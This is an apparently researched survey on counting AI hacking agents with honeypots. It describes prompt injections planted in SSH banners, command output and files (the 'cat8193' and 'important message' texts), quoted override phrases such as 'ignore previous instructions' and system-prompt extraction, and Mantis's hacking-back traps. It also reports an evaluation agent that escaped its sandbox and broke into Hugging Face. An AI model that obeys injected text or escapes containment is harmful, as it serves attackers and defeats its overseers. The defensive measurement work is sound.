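# Measuring the prevalence of AI hacking agents in the wild with honeypots

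## Honeypots, AI hacking agents and the reasons for counting them

A honeypot is a decoy computer connected to the internet to attract attacks. It has no legitimate users, holds no real data, and records what visitors do. Security researchers have used honeypots since at least the 1980s, mostly to collect malicious software and learn about new methods of attack. Since 2024, a few have also used them to count AI hacking agents. An AI hacking agent, or agent, is a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) that chooses and carries out the steps of an attack itself, reading the result of each step before taking the next.

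Laboratory tests can show that a model is able to break into a computer, but not how many people use one to do so. Heckel (2024), in *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats*, found that the best downloadable models were already roughly on a par with a leading commercial one at breaking into easy practice machines. Reworr and Volkov (2025), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, set out their decoys because there was so little evidence about real use.

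How common AI hacking agents are affects practical decisions for defenders. In *SoK*, a survey of honeypots and language models, Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue that designers of the newest honeypots should now build them for agents rather than for simple bots or skilled humans. They also acknowledge that honeypots on the open internet mostly collect large amounts of unsophisticated traffic. Whether their advice is good today or only for some later year depends a great deal on how many agents are currently active.

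### What a decoy records

*Stochastic Tools for Network Intrusion Detection* (2017) quotes Lance Spitzner's definition of a honeypot as "a security resource whose value lies in being probed, attacked, or compromised." On a working server, attacks are hard to distinguish from normal activity. Single log entries contain too little information, as Bridges and colleagues point out, and analysts have to combine many logs, which is slow and requires knowledge of that particular network. Nobody has a legitimate reason to connect to a honeypot, so any connection is suspect by default.

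Suspect traffic is not always hostile, though. Shodan and Censys, search engines that index internet-connected devices instead of web pages, routinely contact public addresses, and so do academic research projects.

Honeypots differ in how much they let a visitor do. A low-interaction honeypot imitates one or two services and gives no access to an operating system. It might answer a login request, record the username and password, and refuse entry. These honeypots are cheap and safe, but *A Survey of Honeypots and Honeynets for Internet of Things* (2021) notes that attackers recognise them easily and that they yield little information. A high-interaction honeypot gives the intruder an operating system to work in and records everything the intruder does, but it needs more upkeep and carries more risk. Medium-interaction honeypots lie in between. The difference matters a lot for detecting AI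 agents, because a password looks the same whether a language model or a script sent it. To tell the two apart, the honeypot has to let the visitor type commands and respond to the output.

Most work on agents so far uses decoys for SSH (Secure Shell), the standard way to log in to a remote machine and type commands on it. The usual software is Cowrie, an open-source honeypot that Michel Oosterhof maintains. In its default, medium-interaction mode, it imitates a Unix system with fake files that a visitor can list and read. It prints plausible replies to the visitor's commands, logs every command and keeps a copy of any file the visitor brings in. In high-interaction mode, it passes the visitor through to another system and records the traffic. In an experimental mode, a language model writes the replies.

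The imitation is imperfect. SANS Internet Storm Center's *DShield (Cowrie) Honeypot Stats and When Sessions Disconnect* compares the honeypot's replies with those of an ordinary Linux machine. A one-line query about disk space returned a figure on the real system but only the word "Size" on the honeypot. An attacker who checks for such differences can leave before doing anything worth recording.

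### What an agent is made of

A language model on its own only produces text. To attack anything, it needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools, runs the commands it writes and returns their output. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes this process as a loop. The model assesses the situation and picks an action, the harness carries it out, and the model reads the response and adjusts its plan. The loop ends when the agent reaches its goal or its limit on steps or time.

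Heckel's harness did this with little equipment. It gave the model four tools: nmap, a network scanner that lists the services on a machine; a command line on a Linux system stocked with hacking software; Metasploit, a library of ready-made attacks; and a "sleep" function for waiting on slow commands. The one-line prompt told the model to report the contents of two files on the target. The model would scan the target, read the list of services, and try an attack that fitted one of them. If the attack failed, it would read the error message and try again.

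The harness determines whether a language model acts as an agent or only as an adviser. PentestGPT, an early research system, wrote attack steps in plain language for a human operator, who ran them and pasted the results back. Pasquini and colleagues wanted an agent to test against, so they left the planning part unchanged and added a module that turned those steps into commands and executed them. The system could then attack without a human operator. On three practice machines that the training site HackTheBox grades "very easy", the agents they tested needed about six actions on average to break in.

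### The noise an agent hides in

Every public internet address receives a steady stream of unsolicited traffic. In April 2025, Kempen, Mok and colleagues (2026, *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation*) rented 336 machines from five cloud companies and set them not to respond to any contact. The machines still logged about 5.7 million packets (the small units in which data travels) a day, or about 17,000 per machine, which is one every five seconds. This traffic has also been growing. *Analyzing Unsolicited Internet Traffic* (2026) cites a rise from 11 million scanning packets a day in 2015 to 345 million in 2024.

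A honeypot that answers connections receives more than stray packets. In *Attacks Come to Those Who Wait*, Munteanu, Suriyanarayanan and colleagues (2025) studied 221 identical honeypots in 55 countries from December 2021 to August 2024. Each completed connection opened a session, which lasted until the visitor disconnected or the honeypot timed out. The researchers counted 546 million SSH sessions, close to 2,500 per honeypot per day.

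| What the visitor did | SSH sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Connected but never tried to log in | 45 million | 8% |
| Tried to log in and failed | 258 million | 47% |
| Logged in and ran nothing | 80 million | 15% |
| Logged in and ran at least one command | 163 million | 30% |

Only the sessions in the last row contain commands that could be used to judge what kind of visitor connected, and most of those sessions are repetitive. Scripted bots, which are conventional attack programs that follow fixed steps and cannot understand text, run the same list of commands on one machine after another. The SANS Internet Storm Center found 1.2 million sessions in logs from six decoys, running from 2022 to March 2026, and 67% of them contained exactly 20 or 22 commands. Nearly all the sessions with 22 commands included the same attempt to change the password.

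An agent's first action does not distinguish it from this background. Every attacking agent that Pasquini and colleagues ran opened with an nmap port scan, as do many bots and human intruders. The length of a visit is not much of a guide either. *A Practical Honeypot-Based Threat Intelligence Framework for Cyber Defence in the Cloud* (2025) describes one SSH decoy that took 12,224 connections, most of them under five seconds long, and suggests human activity as one explanation for the few long ones. The SANS Internet Storm Center's data give reason not to rely on that explanation, because its 22-command sessions, almost certainly the work of one family of scripts, lasted from under two seconds to nearly four minutes.

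Another difficulty with looking for unusual behaviour is that bots change. Munteanu and colleagues saw a shift from 2023 towards sessions that explore a machine before doing anything to it. New bots and revised old ones produce this pattern, though a reader expecting AI could easily attribute it to agents. A better method is needed, ideally a test that an agent can pass and a script cannot.

### Text as a test

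A language model receives both instructions and data as text, and it does not reliably distinguish between them. Someone who can place text where the model will read it can therefore try to give it new instructions, a technique called prompt injection. The injection is direct if the text goes straight into the model's input, as when a user types it into a chatbot. It is indirect if the text is in material that the model fetches while working, such as a web page. A honeypot can only use indirect injection, because its owner can reach the attacker's model only through the honeypot's replies.

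Reworr and Volkov give a harmless example. On most Unix systems, the command `uname -a` prints the name and version of the operating system. On their decoy, it also prints a sentence announcing a secret command, `cat8193`, whose key is the name of the first US president. A scripted bot ignores the sentence and runs the next command on its list. A visitor who types `cat8193 /Washington` has read the sentence, worked out the key and used it. A curious person could do the same, so Reworr and Volkov also time the reply.

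Several researchers developed the idea of a honeypot for AI agents at about the same time. Reworr proposed one in a four-week project for a June 2024 course on AI alignment run by the training organisation BlueDot. Heckel, supervised by Adrian Weller at Cambridge, finished his thesis that August. His thesis, the paper by Reworr and Volkov of Palisade Research, and the one by Pasquini and colleagues all appeared online in October 2024, but their purposes differed.

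Heckel studied prompt injection as a defence. He put his text in the banner of an SSH decoy, the line that a server sends as soon as anyone connects. Nmap copies that line into its scan results, so the agent reads it without logging in. Appeals to the model to stop because the attack was wrong succeeded in one trial out of 18. Text that gave the model a command to run succeeded in 15 out of 18, and all three failures came from GPT-4o after he had warned it to expect an injection. These figures are rough, with only three trials for each combination of model and wording, but commands worked far more often than moral appeals.

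Pasquini and colleagues went further and used prompt injection to disrupt the agent's attack. Their system, Mantis, runs fake services with obvious weaknesses and waits for the agent to exploit one. It then adds text to its next reply, formatted so that a human operator won't see it on screen. In one version, the text leads the agent into an endless tree of fake folders. In the other, it gets the agent to give the defender access to its operator's machine. The three researchers tested this form of hacking back only on isolated systems because of the legal and ethical problems. They reported that Mantis was more than 95% effective against three publicly available agents running on models from the time.

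Those results come from laboratory tests in which the researchers already knew the attacker was an agent. That is a reasonable way to test a defence, since a trap that misses one agent in twenty is still excellent, but it is not enough for counting agents. Reworr and Volkov put their decoys on the open internet to reveal agents nobody knew about, and found eight possible ones in about eight million interactions (single logged contacts, such as a login attempt) over about three months. Estimating the number of agents from these eight detections requires knowing how many agents read the text and ignored it, and how many of the eight were people.

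### Other evidence, and what honeypots add

Evidence of AI hacking agents also comes from sources other than honeypots, each covering a different part of the activity. AI companies publish reports on the misuse of their models, specialists investigate serious break-ins, and victims report attacks to the police, regulators or the press.

| Source | What it covers well | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
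| AI companies' misuse reports | The prompts and accounts behind an attack that used the company's own model | Other companies' models, models running on the attacker's own hardware, and abuse that monitoring missed |
| Incident investigations | The course of one attack on a real target, in detail | Attacks that failed or that nobody noticed |
| Victims' reports | Damage, across many kinds of target | Usually, what was issuing the commands |
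| Honeypots | Attempts on exposed machines, failures included, whatever model is behind them | Attacks on chosen targets, and AI help that stops short of running the attack |

AI companies have the best evidence of whether a model was involved at all, because they hold the conversation itself, while a honeypot's owner has to infer a model's involvement from the attacker's behaviour. As early as 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that several well-resourced hacking groups were using models such as GPT-4 in their daily work.

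But a company can only report what passes through its own service and what its monitoring catches. In the summer of 2024, Heckel ran his attacks through commercial services with a prompt that openly described the model as an AI for cyber operations, and the services never refused or warned him. Monitoring may well be better now. His other point, which is less dated, is that anybody can download an open model, strip out its safety training and run it on private hardware. No company then has a record of the attack to report.

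Investigators and victims start with the damage. An investigator with access to the affected machines may be able to show convincingly that an agent ran a particular attack. But such cases come to light because the attack succeeded, or at least because somebody noticed it, so they aren't a representative sample of attacks. Victims mostly know what they lost, but few could tell from their logs whether a person, a script or a model issued the commands.

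None of these three sources includes the total number of attacks. A company may report fifty abusive accounts and an investigator one agentic break-in, but we can't calculate from either figure what share of all attacks agents carry out. A honeypot logs bots, people and agents in the same way, so its owner can calculate the agents' share of the attacks it logs, provided that the owner can tell the three apart.

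The share covers only what reached those decoys. Reworr and Volkov acknowledge that theirs covered a narrow slice of the internet, and that attackers seeking valuable targets may never touch a public SSH server. Even among indiscriminate scanners, the sample depends heavily on where the sensors are. Kempen and colleagues compared their cloud machines with a long-established monitoring network in San Diego and a recent one in the Netherlands, both of the traditional kind that listens on blocks of unused addresses. Of the 941,000 scanning addresses they identified, only 0.6% appeared at all three. The small overlap is partly due to size, since the San Diego network monitors more than ten million addresses and the cloud one 336, but the scanners also targeted different services in different places.

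## Choosing what to count and which decoys to deploy

Before any traffic arrives, the owner of a honeypot chooses what will count as an attack by an agent and what the decoy will imitate. These choices largely determine the result. If the definition includes every attack on an AI product, the count will be large, but few of the attacks, perhaps none, will come from agents. If the decoy imitates the wrong service, agents may never attack it, even if many are active elsewhere.

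### Four things called AI attacks

Reports of "AI attacks" often mix four things: attacks that an AI agent runs, attacks on AI systems, attacks with tools that an AI wrote, and traffic that carries an AI company's name. Only attacks that an agent runs belong in the count. The other three can happen without a language model choosing any of the steps. They are also much easier to find, which is probably why most of the large reported numbers come from them.

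A count of attacks on AI systems does not show how many of the attackers are AI agents. Many people who run language models on their own machines use Ollama, a program that answers requests over the network and by default asks for no password. GreyNoise, a security company that records internet-wide scanning, deployed decoys that imitate Ollama servers. Its report *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* counts 91,403 attack sessions on them between October 2025 and January 2026. Two addresses produced 80,469 of those sessions, or 88%, in eleven days. They worked through a list of more than 70 model endpoints and repeatedly sent the same few test questions, including "hi", which arrived 32,716 times. A short script could do all of this, so the total is good evidence that somebody is looking for exposed AI servers, but it does not show whether they are using an agent or a script. Amazon's 800%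 rise for 2026, reported in *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026), is also a rise in attacks on AI software.

The terms used in this research make it easy to confuse attacks by AI agents with attacks on AI systems. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) lists "agent-oriented tool use" among the attacks on its imitation Ollama servers, meaning that visitors asked the decoy's supposed model to use tools such as a file reader. The visitors wanted to turn the server into an agent, but may themselves have been simple scripts. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) distinguishes the two more clearly. It contrasts Reworr and Volkov's study of agents that attack ordinary servers with its own decoy, which imitates 14 AI services and records attacks on AI infrastructure.

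An attacker can also have a model write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw, and then launch it like any other script. The model is no longer involved when the attack reaches the victim, so a honeypot records a scripted bot. Some campaigns use models both to write exploits and to carry out attacks. GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* describes an attacker, probably Russian-speaking, who on 31 August 2026 used AI to develop exploits for PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, and tried them in a private lab. The attacker then sent hundreds of agents against real organisations, using a DeepSeek model in OpenAI's Codex harness. Those attacks belong in a count of agents, but they would not if a script had launched the same exploits. A decoy that logged only the opening request might well have recorded the same text in both cases.

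Falsely using an AI company's name takes even less effort. Any program that requests a web page identifies itself in a line called the user agent, which can contain any text. AI companies' crawlers, which collect web pages, send well-known names such as ClaudeBot and GPTBot. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Posing as AI Crawlers* found 13 such names, from eight companies, on requests for files that hold passwords and access keys. Six of the names arrived from the same 824 addresses between 28 July and 23 August 2026. Those six names belong to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, which all publish the address ranges that their crawlers use. None of the 824 addresses was in those ranges.

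Other details also suggest that the six names were forged. Visitors using them never requested robots.txt, the file in which a website states its rules for crawlers, although Anthropic's real crawler requested it more often than anything else. One of the six, Google-Extended, is only a term that website owners write in robots.txt to opt out of AI training. No Google crawler identifies itself by that name, so all 263,849 sessions that used it were forgeries.

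*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a smaller case that suggests a motive. A script looking for key files used between 43 and 473 forged user agents per run, mixing AI crawlers with old browsers. This makes each request seem to come from a different visitor, which defeats limits on requests per visitor. The AI names therefore reveal nothing about what is making the requests. Discarding every session with a crawler's name would also be a mistake, since an agent could forge the same names. It is safer to treat a visitor as a genuine crawler only if its address matches the published list, and to judge everyone else by behaviour.

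### Agents without a criminal operator

Some agents attack with permission or by accident. Security testers can use them on systems that a client has asked them to test, and researchers try out new ones. The honeypot's owner also has to run at least one to find out whether the sensor detects it.

In the most serious accident so far, an agent in an OpenAI evaluation escaped from its isolated environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's timeline, as summarised by the newsletter tl;dr sec, reconstructs about 17,600 actions. Hugging Face faced a real intrusion even though no criminal was directing the agent.

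Such a case should count towards an estimate of how often an exposed server meets an agent, but not towards an estimate of how many criminals have started using agents. Logs are rarely enough to establish the operator's purpose. In the smaller of the two campaigns against GreyNoise's Ollama decoys, 62 addresses tried to make the servers contact outside machines, a common way to confirm that a flaw exists. GreyNoise thought the operators were probably security researchers or people seeking rewards for reporting flaws. Zenity Labs read the same published data and thought criminals were more likely.

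It therefore makes sense to classify each visitor by what chose its steps, and to record its purpose in a separate field that allows "unknown". The honeypot owner's test runs should be excluded from the data.

Genuine traffic from AI companies also needs a label. SANS traced almost all of the repeated requests to its honeypots containing the text "%%target%%" to OpenAI. They came from the company's crawler rather than an attacking agent, although they looked like scans for a weakness.

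### The unit of counting

Even with a fixed definition, the share of agents depends on whether the honeypot owner counts single interactions, whole sessions, addresses or campaigns. An address identifies a machine on the internet, or a network that shares one connection, and a campaign is everything one operator does against many targets.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose one SSH decoy runs for a month. Four operators of scripted bots use 1,998 addresses between them and open 9,900 sessions, each typically consisting of a login and one command. A fifth operator uses an agent, which connects from two addresses and opens 100 sessions, each with a login and 19 commands.

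| Unit | All visitors | The agent | The agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10% |
| Sessions | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| Addresses | 2,000 | 2 | 0.1% |
| Campaigns | 5 | 1 | 20% |

All four percentages are correct, and the largest is 200 times the smallest. A headline could use any of them.

Sessions need to be defined carefully. SSH keeps a connection open for the whole visit, so Munteanu and colleagues could treat each connection as one session. If the invented agent's harness opened a new connection for each command, its 100 sessions would become 1,900 and its share of sessions would rise from 1% to 16%, even though it ran the same commands. Web requests do not share a lasting connection like this, so Elzer and colleagues group requests into one session if they have the same address and user agent, with no gap longer than 30 minutes. This rule is reasonable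 for honest visitors, but a visitor like hrbrmstr's script, which used up to 473 user agents in a run, could appear as hundreds of sessions from one address.

Real data are as lopsided as the example. In Elzer and colleagues' study of four decoys, one address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, more than a fifth of the study's total. At InferD, three of 2,342 addresses sent all 601 requests that carried attack code, so the attack accounts for 2.5% of requests but 0.13% of addresses. Agent detections also cluster by address, and Reworr and Volkov's public dashboard lists several attempts each from some addresses.

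Address counts are also a poor measure of how many operators there are, because one operator can rent hundreds of addresses or run everything from two. A honeypot can also fail to record visitors' addresses. Many honeypots run in containers, which are packaged programs kept apart from the rest of the machine. Hammouchi and Lenzini warn that the standard way of connecting a container to the network replaces every visitor's address with that of an internal gateway, without any error message. The resulting log looks complete but can't be used to count addresses.

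Campaigns are closest to what most people mean by "an attacker". The PaperCut campaign used hundreds of agents from two addresses and compromised at least 440 installations. Counting agents or victims would make it look like many separate attacks, though it had one operator. Researchers can't observe a campaign directly, so they have to infer it from shared tools and habits. hrbrmstr could not tell whether the six rented machines behind the forged crawler names belonged to one person or to several people sharing a script. Hammouchi and Lenzini declined to attribute three addresses in Tunisia and Germany to a single operator, even though all three had the same unusual user agent and nearly identical code.

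The session is probably the best main unit for measuring the share of attacks that come from AI agents. It is the smallest unit that can contain enough behaviour to classify, and one very active visitor distorts a count of sessions less than a count of interactions. Also publishing the number of addresses and the estimated number of campaigns lets readers see whether twenty detected sessions came from twenty attackers or from one that kept returning.

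The share of agents also depends on how far a visitor must get before being counted in the total. One experiment used a decoy MCP server. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, and an MCP server offers such tools to any model that connects. Between May and July 2026, about 1,000 sources reached the decoy, 596 of them communicated using MCP, and 24 went on to exploit the server. These figures come from a summary on OffSeq's threat feed, which credits only "security researchers", does not identify a full report, and gives no figure for agents. If, for illustration, six of the 24 were agents, then agents would make up about 0.6% of the sources that reached the decoy, about 1% of those that used MCP, and 25% of those that exploited the server.

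Speaking the protocol is weak evidence of an AI agent anyway. SANS describes a scanner that sent a correctly formed opening message with a real MCP version number and waited for a reply. A programmer can put that message into a script once and send it to the entire internet. Tool calls to the decoy rose from 39 in May to 877 by mid-July, but very few visitors made them, and one or two busy ones could account for most of the increase.

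### Which service to imitate

SSH has been the usual choice because years of recorded bot traffic exist for comparison and the visitor has to type commands, which leaves a detailed trace. But an SSH decoy only attracts attackers who want SSH servers. The PaperCut attacker built target lists of PaperCut installations, which are web applications, so a network of SSH decoys would probably have recorded nothing of the campaign, whatever its size. Before that, one of the two addresses had been attacking products from Palo Alto, Citrix, SonicWall and other makers of business equipment. Researchers who want to observe this sort of operator need decoys that imitate business software, and have to keep changing them as new flaws come to light.

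Web decoys can give their owner very little to analyze, because the whole attack often comes in a single request. For example, a visitor may ask for a password file and then leave.

MCP decoys seem a natural way to attract agents because their tools come with descriptions written for models to read. Results so far vary widely. GreyNoise's *Deploying MCP Honeypots* describes three set-ups: an open server, one that required a key, and one that imitated a developer's machine with its key exposed. Scanners found all three within days, but nobody attempted an attack specific to MCP. mbgsec's *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025) praises the coverage but notes that GreyNoise had no decoy with its code on GitHub, where an attacker might look for servers.

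Later decoys were busier. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that by the end of January 2026 MCP reconnaissance made up 60% of the attack traffic at decoys run by another company, Pillar Security. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports that visitors exploited two kinds of MCP-related flaw in LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to AI models. Interest in MCP servers has very likely grown, but it is harder to say by how much, because each team deployed a different decoy in a different place and none of these figures separates agents from scripts.

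InferD included an MCP server that could follow a visitor through a series of tool calls, but it recorded no multi-step sessions in eight weeks. Hammouchi and Lenzini, who ran it, call this "primarily a statement about the deployment, not about the world". Their decoy ran on one server and gave only prepared answers, so a capable agent could have recognised it and left. Amazon's MCP decoy, which offered invented tools, did capture what Amazon describes as an agent, but that decoy was part of a network of tens of thousands of sensors.

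Decoys that imitate AI models, often called AI endpoints, receive plenty of traffic, but most of it is shallow. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) reports on 14 of these decoys at the fraud-prevention company Vectoral. Only about 6% of the visiting addresses asked a model to generate anything, and roughly three quarters of the requests were for basic information such as lists of models and version numbers. Fluent English in these decoys' logs is also no sign that a model wrote it, because people write to models in ordinary language too, whereas a full sentence at the command line of an SSH server would be very unusual.

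SSH and business web applications seem better as the main decoys for measuring how common agents are, with a few MCP decoys added to catch agents that look for tools. AI endpoints are better suited to studying theft of computing power and access keys.

### How many decoys, and where

The four deployments of AI-service decoys with published totals differ a lot in scale. Elzer and colleagues built the honeypot Ollure. They also describe HIVE-AI, a honeypot by Yáñez and Tobón that imitates five AI services, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

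| Deployment | Decoys | Duration | Requests | Addresses | Requests per decoy per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollure | 4, on two networks | 84 days | 290,887 | 2,793 | about 870 |
| HIVE-AI | 1 site | 20 days | 16,682 | 1,229 | about 830 |
| InferD | 1 server | 8 weeks | 24,192 | 2,342 | about 430 |
| Vectoral's network | 14 | 4 weeks | 426,832 | 11,312 | about 1,090 |

HIVE-AI and Ollure received almost the same traffic per decoy per day, but Ollure's design has the advantage of allowing comparisons between decoy versions and locations. Elzer and colleagues placed both a simple and a more elaborate version in a commercial data centre in Frankfurt and on a university network. The simple version received about 2.3 times as many requests as the elaborate one in both places, and the data centre received about 3.3 times as many as the university for both versions. With one decoy of each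 kind per location, though, a few very active addresses could account for much of the gap, and the simple and elaborate versions attracted similar numbers of addresses (1,799 and 1,859).

About 65% of the addresses contacted only one of the four decoys, and 8% contacted all four. HIVE-AI's single site was adequate for its purpose, which was to test a system for analysing attacks automatically. But its 1,229 addresses are a weak basis for conclusions about everyone attacking AI services.

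The number of decoys matters even more when the attacks being counted are rare. Suppose an operator attacks a random 1% of machines of the kind the decoys imitate. The chance that at least one of n decoys records the campaign is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. With four decoys that is about 4%, and with 221, the number that Munteanu and colleagues ran, about 89%. The formula assumes that the decoys are chosen independently. Two hundred decoys at neighbouring addresses are likely to receive the same scans, so they raise the chance of detection far less than two hundred scattered ones would.

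Operators don't necessarily choose targets at random, either. The PaperCut attacker obtained targets from Netlas, a search engine like Shodan and Censys. Fewer than half of the addresses that visited Elzer and colleagues' decoys ever requested the front page, where a visitor without prior knowledge might be expected to start. Elzer and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that visitors may have picked their targets from an index such as Shodan. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* notes that the company's scans now readily identify MCP servers.

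A decoy therefore needs to appear in these search engines as the product it imitates. An owner who blocks their scanners to keep the log tidy may also block the way agents find the decoy. The date each search engine first lists the decoy is also worth recording. Traffic starts well before then. *Caught in the Wild* (Fogel and Cohen, 2026) reports that the first probes of an imitation AI-agent gateway came within minutes. Those early visitors are mostly scanning everything, so a trial of a few days may end before operators who work from lists find the decoy.

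Some decoys belong off the public internet. *Decoy MCP Server Honeypot* gives instructions for adding a fake server to the configuration file of a coding assistant such as Claude Code, next to the real ones and under a tempting name like "vault". An intruder who has broken into the machine may find the entry and try it. The decoy can work very well as an alarm, but it only catches people and programs already inside one organisation, so it can't be used to estimate the share of internet attacks that come from AI agents. The owner's assistant reads the same file and might call the fake server by mistake, in which case it would also have to be labelled as an accidental agent.

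### How deep the decoy should go

At InferD, 71% of the addresses sent a single request, and no method could sort those into agents and scripts with any confidence.

A more elaborate decoy can draw out more behaviour, but only from visitors who use its extra features. Ollure's elaborate version remembers which models a visitor has "downloaded", answers simple sums, and pauses for about 53 seconds when the visitor switches models, as real Ollama software would while loading one. These additions made a modest difference. The median address made three requests instead of two, and 69% of addresses came back to the same decoy, against 63% for the simple version. Most of the traffic was automated checks, for which a better imitation matters little. An AI agent might respond quite differently, but these figures are not enough to confirm it.

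Deeper decoys are also riskier, because one that really runs an intruder's commands can be used to attack somebody else. InferD avoids this by executing nothing that visitors submit and blocking every new outgoing connection. However, this makes it easy to expose as a decoy, since its reply to a question with a checkable answer will probably be wrong. For SSH, an imitation shell such as Cowrie, with convincing files and command output, is a sensible compromise, and a few closely watched real systems can show what the imitation misses.

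Bait credentials take little effort to add and show what attackers do with what they steal. hrbrmstr's decoys handed out Amazon cloud keys that had no permissions and raised an alert when anyone tried them. On 29 August 2026 a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets and within ten seconds was trying to use them to run one of Amazon's cheapest AI models. On 3 September an alert revealed a thief at a Brussels address that the sensors' own logs had missed completely. hrbrmstr had left the keys in files that credential thieves routinely request, whereas InferD's planted keys produced nothing because nobody came across them. The speed of the Tokyo attempt is not evidence of an AI agent, although ten seconds is very fast for a person. hrbrmstr attributes the thefts to a script.

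## Detecting agents with embedded instructions and response times

Reworr and Volkov's SSH honeypots at Palisade Research test whether a visitor follows a plain-English instruction, then measure how quickly it replies. Palisade describes the system as an early warning for defenders, and the system's counts have been public since October 2024.

### The server and its hidden instructions

Reworr and Volkov started from Cowrie, which already logs what a visitor types, and followed published advice on disguising it. They made the server report a version of SSH with known weaknesses, which gives attackers a reason to connect. They also replaced Cowrie's default user accounts and some of its standard replies to make the software harder to recognise.

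They placed text for language models in three parts of the server. The first is the banner, a message shown when someone connects. In their published example, the text comes after the password prompt, below the ordinary Debian licence notice, so a visitor would have to log in to see it. Heckel's banner, by contrast, reached any agent that scanned the server.

The second place is the output of common commands such as `uname -a`, where the sentence about the secret command `cat8193` appears in the middle of the system's version details. This covers some agents that miss the banner. If a harness opens a new SSH connection for each command and collects only that command's output, the model usually never receives the login message. Attackers often run `uname` early to find out what kind of machine they have reached, so its output is a sensible place for the text.

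Some of the decoy's files contain similar text. The fewest visitors see this text, because an agent has to get in, look around and open the right file. But an agent that does so is probably searching for passwords or documents, and may well have skipped the other two places.

Mantis hides its injections from human operators, but Reworr and Volkov left theirs visible and relied on response times to distinguish people from agents.

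### A strange command first, then a question

Before the decoys went online, Reworr and Volkov tested them with prototype agents running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The agents followed common designs such as ReAct, in which the model writes out its reasoning before each action. The researchers compared three kinds of injected text. The first was an instruction to ignore previous instructions and do something else. The second was a request to reveal the system prompt, the standing instructions that set out an agent's role and goals. The third was the "important message" attack from AgentDojo, a set of tasks for measuring how easily injected text can take control of an agent.

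The important message poses as a request from the person the agent works for. The decoy's version opens with "This is an important message from me, Sam, to you, LLM" and asks the model to return the command `cat8193` before continuing its task. The model can keep its goal, since the message presents the command as a small job to finish first. The blunt version is a much bigger demand because it tells the model to drop whatever it was doing.

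The "important message" worked better than the order to ignore earlier instructions, as in AgentDojo's results. But it succeeded less often when Reworr and Volkov used the same wording to try to extract the system prompt. Some agents that would run a strange command would not disclose their instructions.

This is why the decoy makes its requests in two steps. It first tries to divert the agent to a harmless command, `cat8193`, and asks about the agent's instructions only if the agent runs that command. The decoy flags any agent that runs the command, so an agent that then refuses to answer the question is still counted. If the decoy had begun with the question, it would have missed agents that refuse to answer it but would have run the command.

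In the published example, a visitor who types `cat8193 /Washington` receives congratulations and a "Level 2" task, which is to write a poem about its initial purpose and goals on the server. An agent in an SSH session can normally reply only by typing, so the poem would appear in the log as an invalid command. A truthful answer might reveal whether the operator was a criminal, a security tester or a student, which is hard to tell from ordinary commands.

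Some responses are better evidence than others that the visitor understood the text. The banner contains the whole one-word command, so a badly written script that sends back part of what it receives might conceivably repeat it by accident. The `uname` version requires an answer, "Washington", that appears nowhere in the text. Palisade Research's *LLM Honeypot Explainer* gives an even simpler question of this kind, "What sound do cats make?" A programmer who had read about the decoy could add the answer to a bot, but it serves no purpose in an ordinary one.

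The same idea works on websites. *Let's Build Together* (Trent, September 2026) introduced Drosera, an open-source decoy meant to distinguish programs driven by a language model from ordinary web bots. Trent reasons that a conventional scraper given a paragraph of English will collect the links and move on, whereas an agent is useful because it acts on what it reads. He describes Drosera as early work and asks readers to find where it fails.

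### What the response time can and cannot separate

In the pre-tests, the GPT-4o agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, even when responding to an injection. Human testers needed several seconds to read the text, work out what it meant and type a reply. Palisade's explainer gives a slightly lower figure for most agents, an average of less than 1.5 seconds per command.

Reworr and Volkov also measured the response times of the bots that attacked the decoys once they were online. Most of these responded in under 1.7 seconds too. A script that sends its next command as soon as the last one finishes is fast because it doesn't have to read or decide anything. A rule that flagged every visitor faster than 1.7 seconds would therefore flag most of the bots in the log.

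Response times are useful only after the injected text has filtered out scripted bots. A visitor that answers a question in plain language is either a person or a language model, and its speed can help tell which. Reworr and Volkov explicitly assume that software bots cannot pass human-like questions and that people cannot respond as quickly as language models.

The dashboard labels a visitor a "potential" agent if it responded to the injected text, and a "confirmed" agent if it also responded at machine speed. The table shows how different kinds of visitor do on both tests.

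| Visitor | Acts on the text | Replies within about 1.7 seconds | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted bot | No | Usually | None |
| Person who ignores the text | No | No | None |
| Person who tries the command | Yes | No | Potential |
| Slow agent that obeys the text | Yes | No | Potential |
| Fast agent that obeys the text | Yes | Yes | Potential and confirmed |
| Agent that ignores the text | No | Sometimes | None |

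The potential grade therefore includes both curious people and slow agents. An agent that reads the text but continues its attack receives no grade, and these two tests can't distinguish it from a bot.

"Confirmed" is also a stronger word than the method justifies, since it means only that the visitor passed both tests.

The 1.7-second figure depends on which agents Reworr and Volkov tested. An agent's response time includes the time it takes for the decoy's output to reach the harness, for the model to write its next command, and for that command to reach the decoy. GPT-4o could write one short command quickly, but a model that reasons at length before each step, or has to write more, takes longer. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) includes part of the log of a newer agent that mostly left about four to nine seconds between requests, although many of those requests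 contained a paragraph of text. Palisade's rule would classify an agent that slow as a "potential" agent at best.

An operator could also add a delay to make an agent look human, but a few seconds per command would slow down an attack on thousands of machines. An agent that still followed the injected instructions would also be counted as a potential agent, though no longer as a confirmed one.

### Two recorded sessions

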